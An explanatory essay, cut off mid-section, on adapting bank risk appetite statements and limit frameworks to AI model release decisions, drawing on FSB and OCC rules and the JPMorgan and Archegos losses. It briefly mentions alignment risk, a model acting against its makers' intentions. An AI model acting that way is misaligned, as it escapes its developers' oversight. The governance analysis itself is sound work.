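# Board-approved risk appetite statements as standing criteria for AI model releases

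## Why a board decides in advance, and what an AI release involves

In a risk appetite statement, a company's board of directors sets down, in numbers and words, what kinds of risk the company may take and how much. Banks are the best-known users, and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, published principles for these statements in 2013. The statements are meant to let managers act between board meetings without asking again, as long as they stay within what the board approved.

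Companies that develop AI accept some risk each time they release a model. Some recent models can find and exploit weaknesses in other people's software, and developers test new ones for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Executives usually weigh these dangers model by model. Whether a board could decide part of this in advance, as a bank's board does for lending, depends on what boards can do and what happens inside a developer before a release.

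### The board and the decisions between its meetings

A company's board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves strategy and large commitments, and answers to the shareholders. It does not run the business from day to day, and most of its members usually work elsewhere or have retired. Jones's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*, a study of US public companies, finds that most boards have eight to 12 directors and three to four committees. A committee is a smaller group of directors who follow one subject, such as the accounts, more closely than the full board can. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a board committee for safety and risk. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its two members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

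Boards commonly meet every quarter, in step with the accounts, and call special meetings for urgent matters. The boards of many large companies meet more often. Decisions still come up between meetings, and a board has three ways to deal with them.

A board can decide on each AI release itself. Responsibility is then clear, and directors can respond to facts that nobody foresaw. But this delays releases, and directors who first meet a technical question in a long briefing paper, with management waiting to proceed, seldom have much basis for challenging its recommendation. If the votes come often enough, they become a formality.

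The board can delegate release decisions without conditions, so that the chief executive decides and tells the board afterwards. This is quick and leaves the judgement with the people who know most. But those people also have launch dates and competitors to think about, and the board may not hear of a bad decision until it is too late to undo it.

A board can also delegate decisions within written conditions. A bank's board might let loan officers lend up to a fixed sum to any one borrower, send larger loans to a senior committee, and rule out some kinds of lending. The officers approve loans every day, and the board receives a report of the totals and any loan outside the rules. These conditions are standing criteria, which the board approves once and managers apply to each decision until the board changes them.

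The main advantage of setting conditions in advance is that directors argue about the limit when no particular deal is under consideration. The weakness is that whoever writes the conditions has to guess which cases will arise. The method also depends on measurement. Anybody can compare the amount of a loan with the ceiling, but where the quantity is open to dispute, the manager who measures it can end up deciding as freely as under delegation without conditions, while appearing to have the board's approval.

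### The steps of an AI release

Most of the steps fall under a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which severe risks it will test for and what it will do if the tests come out badly. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a framework.

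The developer first trains the model on a very large body of text and other data (pretraining), then trains it further on particular tasks and on how to behave. This produces a set of weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, so anyone who steals the weights has the model. The chief executive and the heads of research usually decide when a training run starts. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Amodei wanted the time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend. Amodei also moved more than 100 technical employees to this work.

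A developer makes decisions that carry risk well before anyone asks about a release. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the highest threshold, Critical, needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to build later ones, according to HotNews.ro's *Anthropic amână lansarea noilor modele AI pentru măsuri de siguranță suplimentară*.

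Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, and they overlap with training. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, Anthropic measured how much access to the model helped novices with biological tasks, how well it automated the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions. The developer's own staff design and run most such tests, sometimes with outside testers, and in practice the staff decide when there has been enough testing. A weak test makes a model look safer than it is, so seven of the twelve companies in METR's comparison commit to drawing out a model's full abilities when they test it.

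The developer then compares the results with its capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if its "meaningful counterfactual assistance" would let novices make a biological or chemical threat that is already known. OpenAI counts people with basic technical training in a relevant field as novices. "Counterfactual" assistance is help beyond what the novice could have had with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must have robust safeguards in place before it deploys a model that crosses this threshold.

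No single test shows whether a model is "High". Staff have to infer it from trials, automated tasks and question sets, whose results may conflict, and then judge whether the model's help is "meaningful". Usually a safety team writes the assessment and a group of senior staff accepts or disputes it. A developer can also set a warning level below the threshold, so that it has time to act before a model reaches the threshold itself. Google set one for cyberattacks. In 2025 it reported that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the warning level and that a later version might reach the threshold, so Google sped up its work on safeguards. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes the episode and recommends building such margins into thresholds generally.

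The developer next chooses safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance of harm from a model. They include training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, limiting access and protecting the weights. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model released in two forms. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards, and Mythos went only to customers in Anthropic's trusted access programmes. In the next version, according to Goel in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, Fable's safeguards block most cybersecurity tasks, while vetted security professionals can apply for Mythos. The two products have the same underlying abilities but quite different risks, so a criterion based only on ability could not distinguish them.

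Safety and security teams usually propose the safeguards, and product managers have a say because safeguards also block some honest customers' requests. *November 2026 AI Models* (TecAdmin, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than its predecessor.

The chief executive or a small group of executives normally decides whether to release a model, based on a judgement about residual risk, the risk left after the safeguards are in place. METR found that, in the versions current in late 2025, nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Anthropic has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

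Developers commonly publish their findings in a system card, a technical report on how they built, tested and deployed the model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-priced model, Anthropic judged the alignment risk to be "very low", "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Alignment risk is the danger that the model itself acts against its makers' intentions. A bank director would recognise this situation, in which a risk is acceptable but has risen. A risk appetite statement is meant to settle questions such as how far the risk may rise before somebody outside the release team has to agree.

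Developers keep changing models after release. After Fable 5 came out, Anthropic changed the safeguards on the model's help with building advanced language models, so that they trigger a fallback to an Opus model, and amended the system card to match. It also expanded the programmes that give organisations access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026 list two new features, a way for users to link their bank accounts and a trial for business customers of a function that lets Claude see the user's screen and work in desktop applications. Neither is a new model, but operating a computer lets a model do harm that it could not do in a chat window. Product managers usually make such changes, unless the framework requires a new evaluation.

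### Eight release dates against a quarterly calendar

Anthropic released six models between 9 June and 28 September 2026, about sixteen weeks, and two more by 9 November.

| Date (2026) | Release | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 | – |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | 21 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | 24 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | 39 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | 21 |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | 6 |
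| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 | 9 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | 33 |

The table counts each Mythos model and the Fable model of the same number as one release because they came out together. The June and July dates match Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog that reviewed the Fable 5 system card on 9 June, and Anthropic's dated pages for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, links the three releases of late September and early October by date, and Anthropic's *Announcements* includes the November release. TecAdmin's November list contains no later Anthropic model, so the count was eight at the start of December.

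The eight dates span 153 days, an average of one release every 22 days. A board that meets quarterly has one or two regular meetings in that time. Even a board that met monthly could have missed three releases between meetings, since Anthropic's Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all came out within 15 days. Google also released three models in nine days in November.

The count overstates the problem in one respect. A board has little reason to study a cheap, small model as closely as the most powerful one, and Anthropic itself draws this distinction. It judged that Sonnet 5 did not advance its capability frontier, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes that model as not more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already on general sale. If such releases were excluded, a board that meets quarterly might just keep up. But somebody has to test and compare the models before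 anyone knows which releases to exclude, and if managers do that without a rule from the board, they have already decided what the board sees. The count also leaves out every change to safeguards, access and features between releases.

For a board to approve written criteria once and let managers apply them to one release after another, the criteria would at least have to separate releases that repeat a known risk from releases that add a new one. They would also have to name the evidence a manager may rely on, state the acceptable residual risk in terms that two people could apply and get the same answer, and cover changes to a model already in use. They would need a rule for cases nobody anticipated, which presumably have to go back to the directors. A loan ceiling meets most of these requirements with one number, whereas the capability thresholds developers now write are mostly descriptions.

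Some critics would not accept a board's approval even of well-drafted criteria. Newman and colleagues argue that private companies must not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough, and they want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds and oversee them. Board approval would move the choice of an acceptable level of risk from the people who launch the models to the people who can dismiss them, but the choice would still be made inside the company.

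## The Financial Stability Board's 2013 principles

A limit on loan size covers only a small part of a large bank's risks. The bank also trades bonds, holds deposits that customers can withdraw at any time, and depends on computer systems that sometimes fail. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators wanted large banks to set limits on all these risks together. In October 2011 the Financial Stability Board reported that few financial firms had a working system for this, with measures that both the firm and its supervisors could use.

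The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009. Its members are mostly finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and its recommendations bind nobody until national authorities adopt them. It was most concerned with firms whose collapse could bring down others. Such a firm may expect a government rescue and so take more risk, which economists call moral hazard. Closer supervision was part of the remedy, but to judge whether a bank is taking too much risk, a supervisor needs to know how much risk its directors intended.

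In February 2013 the Financial Stability Board published a peer review of how financial firms govern risk. One of its five recommendations was to write guidance on what a good risk appetite framework contains, with common definitions, because the terms meant different things across countries and even within single firms. The Board published *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) that November, a general 12-page document meant mainly for the largest firms. Smaller firms, including insurers, may apply it in proportion to their size and complexity.

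### The definitions

Risk capacity is the most risk a firm can take on with its present resources before it breaks a constraint. Constraints can include regulators' minimum capital requirements, the cash needed to meet withdrawals, the firm's duties to depositors and other customers, and the limits of its expertise and computer systems. A bank that cannot value a complicated product has little capacity to trade it, however much capital it holds.

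Risk appetite is the total level and types of risk that a firm is willing to take, within its capacity, to reach its goals. Capacity depends on the firm's circumstances, but the board chooses the appetite and can set it far below capacity.

The risk appetite statement sets out in writing the risks a firm is willing to accept and those it wants to avoid. It gives numerical measures, usually relative to earnings, capital or liquidity, and describes in words the risks that are hard to measure, such as misconduct, money laundering and damage to reputation.

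Risk limits then divide the total among business units, subsidiaries and kinds of risk. They can also cap concentrations, such as lending to one industry or country. The risk profile is the firm's assessment of the risk it is carrying at a given moment. The firm can compare the profile with its limits to find breaches, and with its capacity to see how much more risk it could take before it was in serious trouble.

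The risk appetite framework is all of this plus the processes, controls and computer systems behind the numbers. Some writers use "risk tolerance" for one or another of these ideas, but the Financial Stability Board dropped the term for clarity.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital, the money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Given the size and riskiness of its assets, regulators require it to keep at least $8 billion. Its risk capacity is therefore $2 billion, the amount it can lose before it breaks the rule, provided that no other constraint, such as a shortage of cash, would limit it sooner.

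The directors do not want to come close to that point. They decide that the bank should lose no more than $1.2 billion even in a very bad year, the kind that happens about once in 25 years. They allot $700 million of this to lending, $200 million to operational failures such as fraud and system crashes, and $300 million to trading. The bank's executives then split the trading allowance between two desks.

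| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capital | $10 billion |
| Minimum capital under the rules | $8 billion |
| Risk capacity | $2 billion |
| Risk appetite | $1.2 billion |
| Share for trading | $300 million |
| Bond desk's limit | $180 million |
| Currency desk's limit | $120 million |

A bank can't use its yearly loss as a daily control, because it measures that loss only after the money is gone. Each evening, the risk department therefore calculates each desk's stress loss, which is what the desk would lose on its current positions if markets moved in a set way. For the bond desk, the scenario is a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates. The desk holds $2.5 billion of bonds whose price would fall by about 6%, so its stress loss is about $150 million.

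Then the desk buys another $750 million of the same bonds. Its stress loss rises to $195 million, which is $15 million over the limit, so the desk is in breach even though it has not lost any money.

The head of the desk must promptly tell senior managers, including the chief risk officer, who oversees how risk is measured and monitored. The risk officer checks the totals. The currency desk's stress loss is $70 million, so the total for trading is $265 million, which is within its allowance. The simplest remedy is for the bond desk to sell $250 million of bonds, which brings its stress loss back to $180 million. The directors can read about the episode in their regular risk report.

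Suppose instead that the currency desk's stress loss had risen to $115 million on the same day, with lending at $700 million and operational risk at $195 million. The bank's total would be $1.205 billion, more than the board approved. The risk officer would have to tell the chief executive and the board promptly. The chief executive also needs a policy on when to notify the supervisor of serious breaches.

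Adding the two desks' limits assumes both have their worst year at once. If their losses were independent and normally distributed, the combined loss at the same level of probability would be the square root of 180² + 120², or about $216 million. A bank that relied on this could give the desks limits of about $250 million and $166 million under the same $300 million total. But markets that usually move separately tend to fall together in a crisis. Firms should therefore consider how risks in different units interact, and stress-test the whole firm as well as its parts.

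### Who does what

The chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer develop the risk appetite statement with the board, which must approve it. The executives then translate it into limits for the business units. Unit heads are accountable for the risk in their units and must not interfere with the chief risk officer's independent work.

After approving the statement, the directors have to compare the risk profile with its limits regularly, make sure someone acts on breaches, and question managers about any activity outside it. They also check that pay schemes encourage staff to stay within the limits, since a bond trader whose bonus depends only on profit has a strong incentive to take more risk.

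Internal audit, the department that checks a company's own controls, or an outside assessor reviews the whole arrangement. They check whether breaches are reported to the right people and whether the measurement methods are sound. Sound measurement matters because a $180 million limit on a desk's stress loss is of little use if a bad model calculates that loss.

A weakness of the scheme is that executives propose the limits on their own risk-taking. The safeguards are an independent risk officer, the audit and directors' questions. An AI developer that copied the scheme would need someone in the risk officer's position with the standing to report a bad evaluation result to the board when the people responsible for the launch would rather delay reporting it.

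### Raising one limit while the total stays fixed

Suppose the bond desk has a good reason to keep its extra bonds. The currency desk is using only $70 million of its $120 million limit, so the risk officer could move $30 million of that limit to the bond desk. The bond desk's limit would then be $210 million and the currency desk's $90 million, and trading would still have the $300 million total that the board approved.

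The Financial Stability Board wants frameworks to let firms move risk limits between units, so that a unit can take up an opportunity while the firm stays within its agreed appetite. Such moves need approval "by senior management and the board as appropriate", so each firm decides who signs off. A board might let the risk officer shift up to $50 million between desks on her own authority and ask to be told about anything larger. Managers could then act the same day, while the directors kept control of the firm's overall risk appetite.

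A firm can also make room by reducing risk in another unit or by increasing its capacity, for instance by selling new shares. More capacity does not always raise the appetite, however. If our bank raised $500 million, its capacity would grow to $2.5 billion, but its appetite would stay at $1.2 billion unless the board had defined it as a proportion of capacity. If that proportion were 60%, the appetite would rise to $1.5 billion without another vote.

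This depends on measuring risks in a common unit. A bank can trade a dollar of possible loss on bonds for a dollar of possible loss on currencies. An AI developer has no similar unit for trading a little less risk from cyberattacks for a little more from biological weapons, and few people would want it to make that trade. Its board could still set a limit for each danger, but managers would have less room to trade one risk for another between board meetings.

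*Managing Risk in Cards Portfolios* (Eder, Labonne and colleagues, 2024), a study by Federal Reserve staff, examines how often banks move their limits in practice. It uses the limits and measured values in four large banks' monthly internal reports on their credit card business from 2014 to 2021. Each bank tracked between 40 and 150 measures, and the study concentrated on 79 that concern outstanding balances. Some banks used a single red threshold, while others added a lower amber one as an early warning. In the study's illustration, the amber line is at 1.2% and the red line at 1.4%.

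Banks generally aimed to use 70% to 80% of a limit. Breaches of the red line were rare, with at most a couple in any month, and most threshold changes happened at the scheduled annual review. But a threshold was more likely to change in the month after a breach, or after a measure had passed 90% of its limit. This timing makes the changes look like a way to excuse breaches, but Eder and colleagues point out that most breaches led to real remedies, such as tighter credit standards, and that a business unit could not change a threshold without the risk managers' agreement. Their regressions show when thresholds changed, but cannot distinguish sensible adjustments from excuses.

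The banks also had separate recession plans, which set out steps like tightening credit if an early warning indicator, such as unemployment claims, crossed its threshold. Their risk appetite changed little when the pandemic arrived in 2020, although the researchers think the banks used many of these plans.

### Tests for a well-drafted statement

Under the principles, limits should be measurable and should not be "overly complicated, ambiguous, or subjective". They should suit the firm's actual portfolio, and staff should check them regularly. A long list of limits covers more risks but takes more work to monitor, so a firm has to decide how many it can use in practice.

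Under the principles, a bank's risk limits should not be based strictly on comparison with other firms or simply repeat the regulator's minimum. A bank can consider how much its rivals lend, but their lending is not a sufficient reason to lend as much. AI developers debate the same issue when they discuss marginal risk, the risk a release adds given what rivals have already released.

Despite the rule about measurement, the statement must also cover risks the firm cannot count, such as misconduct. For these, it should explain in words why the firm accepts or avoids them, and set some boundary or indicator that people can monitor. Our bank might write that it does not accept the mis-selling of investments to retired customers. The boundary could be a ban on selling them certain products, and the indicator could be the number of complaints the bank upholds for every 10,000 accounts. The card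 portfolios had similar measures, which counted adverse events and were normally zero.

Under these tests, OpenAI could keep the word "meaningful" in its High threshold for biology, but it would need to add an indicator, such as the difference in success between novices with the model and novices without it, and a figure at which somebody has to act.

A statement should also record the main assumptions behind the firm's plans at the time of approval. In the example, the board accepted a scenario in which interest rates rise by one percentage point. In that scenario, a bond desk exactly at its limit, holding $3 billion of bonds, would lose $180 million. If rates rose by two points, it would lose about $360 million, more than the allowance for all trading, although no report had shown a breach. If the assumption is written down, a director who sees rates climbing quickly has a reason to reopen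 discussion of the limit. For an AI model, a comparable assumption might be that users cannot get around its refusals, or that nobody has stolen the weights.

A risk appetite statement should be easy to understand. It may be spread over several documents as long as the board gets a compact view of the whole.

### Approving a statement and noting it

At some firms, senior managers approved the risk appetite statement and the board only "noted" it. A board that notes a document acknowledges having seen it but makes no decision about it, so the limits remain those set by the executives.

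The Financial Stability Board requires boards to approve the risk appetite statement because, it says, boards that approve the statement tend to understand the firm's risk appetite better than boards that only note it. It gives no figures to support this, and the causation could run the other way, since directors who already understand the risks are probably more likely to insist on a vote.

Supervisors should check, where appropriate, that the board did not merely "rubber stamp" management's recommendation, for example by reading the minutes or talking to directors and managers. They should also look for evidence that the board understands how managers interpret and apply the limits. In the invented bank, useful minutes would show that directors asked what a repeat of 2008 would cost, or that they saw a version with a limit of $900 million and gave reasons for preferring $1.2 billion. A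 supervisor would learn very little from a minute recording only that the board considered and approved the paper.

The same check would suit an AI developer. A developer can truthfully say its board approved a safety framework whether the board argued for an hour over each threshold or just voted at the end of a long meeting. Outsiders rarely see the minutes, whereas a bank supervisor can ask for them.

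### The US heightened standards

In 2010, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, began informally pressing large banks to manage risk better. It turned these expectations into written guidelines, called heightened standards, in 2014. A footnote in the final guidelines (OCC, 2014) cites the Financial Stability Board's peer review and principles. The guidelines apply to banks with average assets of at least $50 billion and to smaller banks in the same corporate groups.

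The OCC guidelines are more specific than the 2013 principles, above all about timing. The board or its risk committee reviews and approves the statement at least once a year. An independent risk department reports to them at least quarterly on how the bank's risk profile compares with its appetite. Limits should be low enough to make managers and directors reduce risk before the bank's earnings, liquidity or capital are in danger.

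A bank needs procedures for breaches that separate serious cases from minor ones and specify when and how to inform the board, internal audit and the OCC. The bank must describe in writing how it resolved the breach or will resolve it. The consequences must take account of how large a breach was and how often it recurs. For example, if a trader exceeds a limit by a small amount every month, the consequences should reflect the earlier breaches.

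The guidelines also protect the chief risk executive from the people whose risks the role measures. The board or its risk committee approves the risk executive's appointment, removal and annual pay, and the risk executive can go to the directors at any time. The risk department must tell the board about significant disagreements with the chief executive about a risk, and about significant cases where the chief executive is not following the framework. An AI developer could adopt this rule without solving any measurement problem, since it requires only that the directors be told of the disagreement.

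The OCC has since proposed raising the threshold for the standards from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight (Federal Register, 30 December 2025). It criticized the "extreme prescriptiveness" of the guidelines and wanted to give boards more time for strategy and the main financial risks. It estimated that compliance takes each bank 3,776 hours a year, worth about $495,000. It also estimated total savings of $13 million to $233 million a year, depending mostly on how many staff the banks would cut. It accepted that some banks might spend less on managing risk but thought the danger low because other safety rules would still apply.

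The OCC also asked whether to rescind the guidelines altogether and whether to revise the provisions on risk appetite statements. The comment period ended on 2 March 2026. As of 24 August, the published guidelines still had the $50 billion threshold.

The OCC (2023) listed eight risks that a bank's framework must cover, including reputation risk. The 2026 text omits reputation risk and lists the other seven. In April the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, issued a rule that stops them criticising a bank over its reputation, effective from June. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agencies made the change because, in their experience, reputation risk had not helped to predict bank failures and had made examinations more subjective.

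This conflicts with the 2013 principles, which include reputation among the risks a statement should address. The two positions are easier to reconcile if one separates the limits a board sets for itself from the rules an official enforces with penalties. A board can set a rough indicator for reputation and change it if it works badly, but a bank that faces a penalty needs to know the rule beforehand. Under the OCC's guidelines, the statement should still describe how a bank will assess risks that are hard to quantify.

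National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026) describes a further rule, which took effect on 2 November and narrows what examiners can demand. Examiners from the two agencies can now issue a formal finding, which a bank must correct, only for conduct that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm or for an actual violation of banking law. They may mention lesser weaknesses as observations, which nobody has to present to the board. An examiner who discovers that directors merely noted a risk appetite statement may therefore have little to enforce unless there is a financial consequence.

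Banks that use AI do not need a separate risk appetite statement for it. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the OCC told its examiners in November to treat AI as a factor that may add to or change the risks a bank already manages, such as fraud, cybersecurity and bad credit decisions. This approach makes sense for a bank that buys a chatbot, but it is less useful to the company that built the model, whose main risks do not fit the existing categories.

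### Criticism of the concept

Some critics think risk appetite statements are unsound even when a careful board uses them. Norman Marks, a former audit executive who writes about risk management, regards risk appetite as a flawed concept. One reason to doubt it is that risk is not a single amount. A bank may face a small chance of a huge loss from fraud and a large chance of modest losses on credit cards, and the sum of the two describes neither. The $1.2 billion in the example is less precise than it looks, because it depends on the scenario chosen for each kind of risk and on a guess about how far those scenarios would coincide.

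The 2013 principles partly address this problem because the statement should set a maximum for each material risk as well as for the total. A bank that distrusts its total can still use the separate limits. These limits help less with reallocation, which requires a total that people trust.

Another difficulty is that a limit covers risk but not the reward people take it for. A desk can stay within its limit while taking risks that earn nothing, and a manager may turn down an excellent opportunity because it would exceed the limit by 2%. The Financial Stability Board says that a framework should help a firm evaluate opportunities as well as guard against excessive risk, and the procedure for raising a unit's limit exists for such cases. A quick route for exceptions reduces the number of lost opportunities, provided exceptions stay rare enough that the limit still constrains risk-taking.

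Another complaint is that bank examiners concentrate on processes, policies and committees at the expense of a bank's actual financial condition. Jeremy Newell made this criticism in 2023 congressional testimony, which the OCC's 2025 proposal quotes. A bank can have an approved statement, quarterly reports and full procedures while its bond portfolio loses value. The cases of three banks that lost large sums despite having limits test this complaint more directly than any argument about principle.

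Some evidence favours the frameworks. Eder and colleagues cite interviews by Gontarek and Bender (2019), in which people who work on risk governance indicated that monitoring seemed to improve after firms adopted a framework, and that firms took more account of their total risk. They also cite Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), who found that a strong and independent risk department can reduce a bank's exposure to extreme losses. People who run a system are likely to judge it favourably, and the second finding is more about the risk department than the written framework. Still, together the findings suggest that a written limit helps most where someone independent measures risk against it.

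The banks in the card study also aimed to use most of each limit, with a median target of 73%. That is sensible when the risk earns interest, but it makes the limit partly a target. Outsiders would bear much of the harm from a dangerous AI model, so a board that limits those dangers would have to say whether it wants managers to take on risk up to the limit.

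## Three bank losses where limits existed

Between 2012 and 2023, three large banks went far past their own written limits, and each then lost billions of dollars. JPMorgan exceeded its limits before the Financial Stability Board published its principles, and Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank exceeded theirs years afterwards. All three had risk staff and regular reports. Outsiders can trace from the later inquiries who saw the figures and when the limits stopped having any effect. A board drafting its own statement can include a rule for what happens when a limit is no longer being followed.

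### JPMorgan, 2012: a new model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank described the portfolio as protection against a credit crisis. In the first three months of 2012, the traders roughly tripled its face value, from $51 billion to $157 billion, according to a March 2013 report by a US Senate subcommittee.

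The main limit used value at risk, an estimate of the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in twenty. The estimate comes from past price movements, so it is a poor guide to how large the worst losses could be, and two reasonable models can give different figures for the same portfolio.

The office had a value-at-risk limit of $95 million, and the whole bank had one of $125 million. In January 2012 the office exceeded its own limit and pushed the bank over the larger one for several days. Senior people knew, and the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million. According to the request he approved, a new model for the office was coming and would lower the value-at-risk figure.

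The new model came into use at the end of January. The office's value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, well inside the limit, although the traders had not reduced their positions. They kept adding to those positions for another two months.

The person who built the model worked for the office whose risk it measured and had never built a value-at-risk model before. The bank's separate model review group approved it after limited testing. The model ran partly on spreadsheets into which staff copied figures by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two rates when the modeller had meant to use their average, which halved the result and made prices look much steadier than they were. JPMorgan's internal task force on the losses could not determine exactly how much this error had lowered the total risk estimate.

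Other measures still showed warning signs. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's limits and advisory levels between 1 January and 30 April 2012, about four per trading day. By contrast, breaches were rare in the card portfolios that Eder and colleagues studied. Staff also used a broader measure to estimate a possible one-year loss of $6.3 billion, but a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as garbage.

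The task force found that people in the office failed to escalate the problem to the bank's senior management and the board, according to CFO, a trade publication for finance executives. The task force also thought that Dimon "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told". He had known since January that the office was over a limit, but the new model appeared to have solved that problem.

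On 10 May 2012 JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about $2 billion since the start of April. Its quarterly report of the same day described its disclosure controls as effective, as the SEC, the US securities regulator, noted in a later order. JPMorgan went back to the old model and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. Senate investigators found that the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year. In January 2013 the bank agreed to consent orders, which are binding settlements, with the Federal Reserve and the OCC. It told investors that many of the actions in the orders matched what its own task force and a committee of its directors had recommended.

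A board could respond to this case with a rule on who may change a measure:

> Nobody in a business unit may change how the bank measures that unit's risk. The chief risk officer may adopt a new method after reporting the old and new figures together to the board's risk committee for three months. A change of method does not end a breach.

Under this rule the committee would have seen $132 million and $66 million next to a limit of $95 million. A director with no knowledge of derivatives could then have asked which positions the traders had sold. The rule has a drawback, because some new models are better, and a unit with an overcautious old model would remain bound by it for another three months. A board could shorten the period for a unit that is inside its limit on both figures, since nobody gains an immediate advantage from the change in that case.

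An AI developer faces the same temptation when a model scores badly on an evaluation and somebody proposes a more realistic test. The new test may well be better, but the people proposing it may also want to launch the model. Reporting both results would let directors see how much of the change in score came from the test.

### Credit Suisse, 2020 to 2021: a tolerated breach

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. When it collapsed in March 2021, Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. The bank's directors commissioned the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate, and its lawyers conducted more than 80 interviews for Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

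Archegos held most of its positions at Credit Suisse through swaps. In these swaps, the bank pays the client any rise in a share price and collects any fall, and usually buys the shares itself to offset these payments. The bank asks for a deposit, called margin, in case the price falls and the client cannot pay. Until 2019, Archegos posted an average margin of 20% on its swaps. It then asked for a lower rate, arguing that another bank required less, and Credit Suisse cut the standard rate to 7.5%.

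The margin on each swap also stayed fixed in dollars. Suppose Archegos takes a $100 million position and posts $7.5 million. The shares rise by half, so the bank pays out $50 million in gains, and the deposit now covers only 5% of a $150 million position. If the shares then lose a fifth of their value and Archegos defaults, the bank is owed $30 million and holds $7.5 million. A client whose shares rose therefore became riskier for the bank while looking richer and safer on paper.

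The bank's credit risk department, which was independent of the traders, set two limits for Archegos. One was on potential exposure, an estimate of the most the bank might lose if the client defaulted, excluding the worst 5% of outcomes. The other was on scenario exposure, the stress loss calculated for a particular market crash.

| Date | Potential exposure | Limit | Scenario exposure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
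| April 2020 | Over $200 million | $20 million | – | $250 million |
| 16 July 2020 | – | $20 million | Over $600 million | $250 million |
| 22 July 2020 | – | $20 million | $828 million | $250 million |
| August 2020 | Nearly $530 million | $20 million | About $800 million | $250 million |
| 1 September 2020 | – | $20 million | Nearly $500 million (milder scenario) | $250 million |
| Early 2021 | Still over | $50 million | Still over | $500 million |

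The drop at the start of September came from a change of scenario. The trading side of the bank argued that a severe crash was too harsh a test for a client that held easily sold shares in large companies, and proposed a "Bad Week" scenario instead. The risk department agreed and used the milder test until February 2021, but Archegos was over the limit on that test too.

The bank made several other adjustments of this kind. In the autumn, while it was moving Archegos's swaps from one British subsidiary to another as part of a wider reorganisation, the traders and the credit risk department twice asked for a temporary increase in the first subsidiary's appetite for scenario losses. The senior risk officer in Britain approved it without comment. The second subsidiary had a higher appetite, $800 million, and Archegos exceeded it immediately. In January 2021 the credit risk department downgraded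 Archegos and in the same review recommended raising its limit to $50 million. The bank's guidance capped potential exposure for clients with the new rating at $10 million, so the higher limit needed an exception, which the investment bank's chief risk officer signed in February.

Archegos could also improve its figures without becoming much safer. The scenarios applied the same shock to the whole market, and Archegos added bets against broad share indices, which would gain in a general fall. These bets made room for it to grow its positions but gave little protection against the main danger, a fall in the few companies that made up most of its portfolio.

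Many people at the bank knew about the breaches. Archegos appeared on lists of clients in breach for much of 2020, and the heads of the business received reports with its figures. An analyst in the credit risk department warned his supervisor that the traders' own risk team had too few reliable staff and that a salesperson was running it. The team's new head had spent years selling the bank's services to Archegos. After the method for calculating potential exposure changed in January 2020, staff also stopped believing the figures, and they discounted the breaches without replacing the measure.

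The directors had asked about this kind of risk. In March 2020 Credit Suisse had lost $214 million on another fund, Malachite, which had also gone past its limits. The board demanded an investigation and received regular updates on the remedies. One remedy was a new committee of senior investment bank executives to examine clients who brought in little revenue relative to the exposure they created.

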